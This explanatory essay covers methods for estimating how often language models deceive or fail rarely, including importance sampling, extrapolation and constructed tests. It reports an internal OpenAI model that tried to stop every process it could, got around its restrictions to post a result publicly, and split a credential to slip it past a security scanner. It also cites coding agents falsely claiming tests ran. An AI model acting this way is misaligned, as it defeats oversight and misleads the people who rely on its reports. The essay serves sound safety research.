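The absence of severity 4 cases is only partly reassuring. If OpenAI used about 120,000 tasks, as Williams and colleagues did in a similar experiment, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 40,000.

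A severity rating may also depend on luck. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out and did nothing, and OpenAI rated the incident low-severity. That rating is reasonable as a record of the damage done, but a forecast of future damage should include the chance that the command works next time.

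### How often users rely on false claims

None of the studies described here measured how often users notice or act on an assistant's false claims about its own work. This is probably the least understood term in the formula, and the evidence on it is indirect.

Some of that evidence comes from programming. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Of the pull requests that a coding agent wrote and developers accepted, more than half were added to the program unchanged. This suggests that false claims about testing could often go unnoticed if developers took the agent's word for it. But the developers may have checked the code and found nothing to change, and the figure leaves out the pull requests they rejected.

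The conversations that ChatGPT users reported for factual errors show that some people notice mistakes. They don't show what share of mistakes people notice, because the set leaves out errors that nobody reported. A model's false claims about its own actions are probably harder to spot. A user can look up a date, but to check whether a model ran a test, the user may have to inspect its logs or run the test again.

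People can also act on a model's work before anyone can withdraw it. During an internal evaluation, the long-running model in OpenAI's July report found a faster way to train a small language model. It then got around its restrictions and posted the result publicly, although it had been told to post only to Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several people had already used the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. The method worked, so this wasn't deception, but a false result could spread in the same way.

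### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

The backups example assumes the developer knows the rate of the severe kind. Ordinary sampling can't measure that rate when failures are very rare. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million will contain 0.1 cases on average, so there is about a 90% chance of finding none. Finding none would also be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3 in a million, which is 30 times the actual rate.

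Rare failures still matter because people use these models so much. At one billion answers a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million answers would happen 100 times a day. Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 0.003% for their search of GPT-5.4's answers. At the same volume, a new behaviour just below that threshold could occur almost 29,000 times a day.

One remedy is to sample more heavily where failures are likely and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose the failure happens only after a tool breaks, tools break in 1% of conversations, and the failure occurs in 1 in 100,000 of those conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations with broken tools would contain about 10 failures. Multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 1% would give the overall rate of 1 in 10 million.

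This works only if the developer knows where to look. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that language models' failures follow systematic patterns, which makes targeted sampling more efficient. But a developer that sampled only conversations with broken tools would miss the same failure elsewhere. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides the data into groups and, within each group, samples more heavily from the cases most likely to be errors. The grouping gives some protection when the developer predicts poorly where the errors are.

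### Extrapolating from smaller tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model will show a given behaviour in response. The highest of these probabilities is usually greater in a larger set, and they found that it rises fairly regularly as the set grows.

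Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in 10³, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10². The exponent has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2. The method assumes it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. The next exponents would be about 1.33 and 0.89, giving probabilities of roughly 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

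When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual risk. Most of these forecasts were for the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is simpler to measure than deception. The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same population, so a developer couldn't use it to forecast deception in ordinary ChatGPT use from a test full of deliberately broken tools.

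Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model will give a rare answer to a particular prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to make the behaviour more common, sample from the altered model, and give each answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability from the altered model

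To estimate the rate, researchers add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by the total number of answers. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, with an average weight of 1 in 2,000. The estimate for the original model is (100 ÷ 500) × (1 ÷ 2,000), or 1 in 10,000. A researcher who sampled 500 answers from the original model would probably see no harmful ones.

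Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also tested the method on sycophancy and invented facts, which are closer to deception, but only on two small models and with 20 leading prompts for each behavior.

Their results also show why an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to overall use. They had another model reword harmful questions without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A production rate has to average over all the ways people phrase a request.

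This method is especially sensitive to grading errors because an honest answer that the original model often writes can have a weight of 1 or more. If the grader wrongly flagged one such answer in a sample of 500, the estimate would rise by at least 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the true rate if that rate is 1 in 10,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues instead use the difference between a model before and after safety training. They undo the effect of the training, then keep going in that direction until the failure is common enough to measure. They estimate how quickly the failure rate changes along the way and extrapolate back to the trained model's rate. In their main example, a model sometimes wrote an insecure comparison of two secret tokens. The altered model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, whereas 2,000 attempts with the trained model would typically produce no failures.

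Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled answers. On the published results, this is the most accurate of these methods, but a simple program could identify the insecure code. Identifying deception is much less certain, because a grader has to judge whether a model knew that its answer was false.

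Both methods need access to a model's internals or its detailed probabilities. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and answers. It finds the more extreme answers in a sample, searches near the prompts that produced them for still more extreme ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. If three stages each keep the top 10% of answers, and 20% of the answers in a fourth stage reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

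Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate, with as few as 200 evaluations, how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers. The prompts were artificial, and they warn that the probabilities are not estimates for real use. Length is also easy to measure by degrees, so one can search for longer and longer answers, but there are fewer intermediate steps toward a lie about whether a test ran.

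OpenAI could try the more accurate methods on severe kinds of deception, because it has the access to its own models that those methods require. The methods would first need to be validated on those kinds of deception.

### What constructed tests contribute

Expected harm across all users is useful, but someone who runs a coding agent all day also needs to know how often it will deceive in that kind of work. Suppose that person gives it 50 tasks a day, and 20 of them have an obstacle like those in OpenAI's coding test. At GPT-5 Thinking's test rate of 17%, those 20 tasks would produce about 3.4 deceptive answers a day. At the production rate of 2.1%, all 50 tasks would produce about 1. The test rate is the better guide for this user, especially since the published ChatGPT samples exclude Codex.

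A test can also create a dangerous situation that has never happened in real use, so a tester can check whether a model would falsify a safety reading before anyone depends on one. The result doesn't show how often the situation will arise, but a developer may reasonably decide that even a low rate of deception in it is unacceptable.

Constructed tests can also be run before release. Deployment simulations can too, but they depend on past conversations, and OpenAI had little experience to draw on for its long-running model. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests missed the problem, and the company discovered it during limited internal use. It then paused access and built new tests from the incidents.

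OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, but gives no figures for the safety improvement. This is still the most direct support so far for using constructed tests to reduce harm. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, added a monitor that could pause its work, and gave users more control, but it doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The production use was internal, so the result may not apply to public use.

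The incidents also weren't mainly about deception. In one, the model split an access credential into pieces to get it past a security scanner and openly told the user what it was doing. A grader following OpenAI's definition should count that answer as honest, so a developer that tracked only deception would have missed behaviour serious enough to contribute to the pause.
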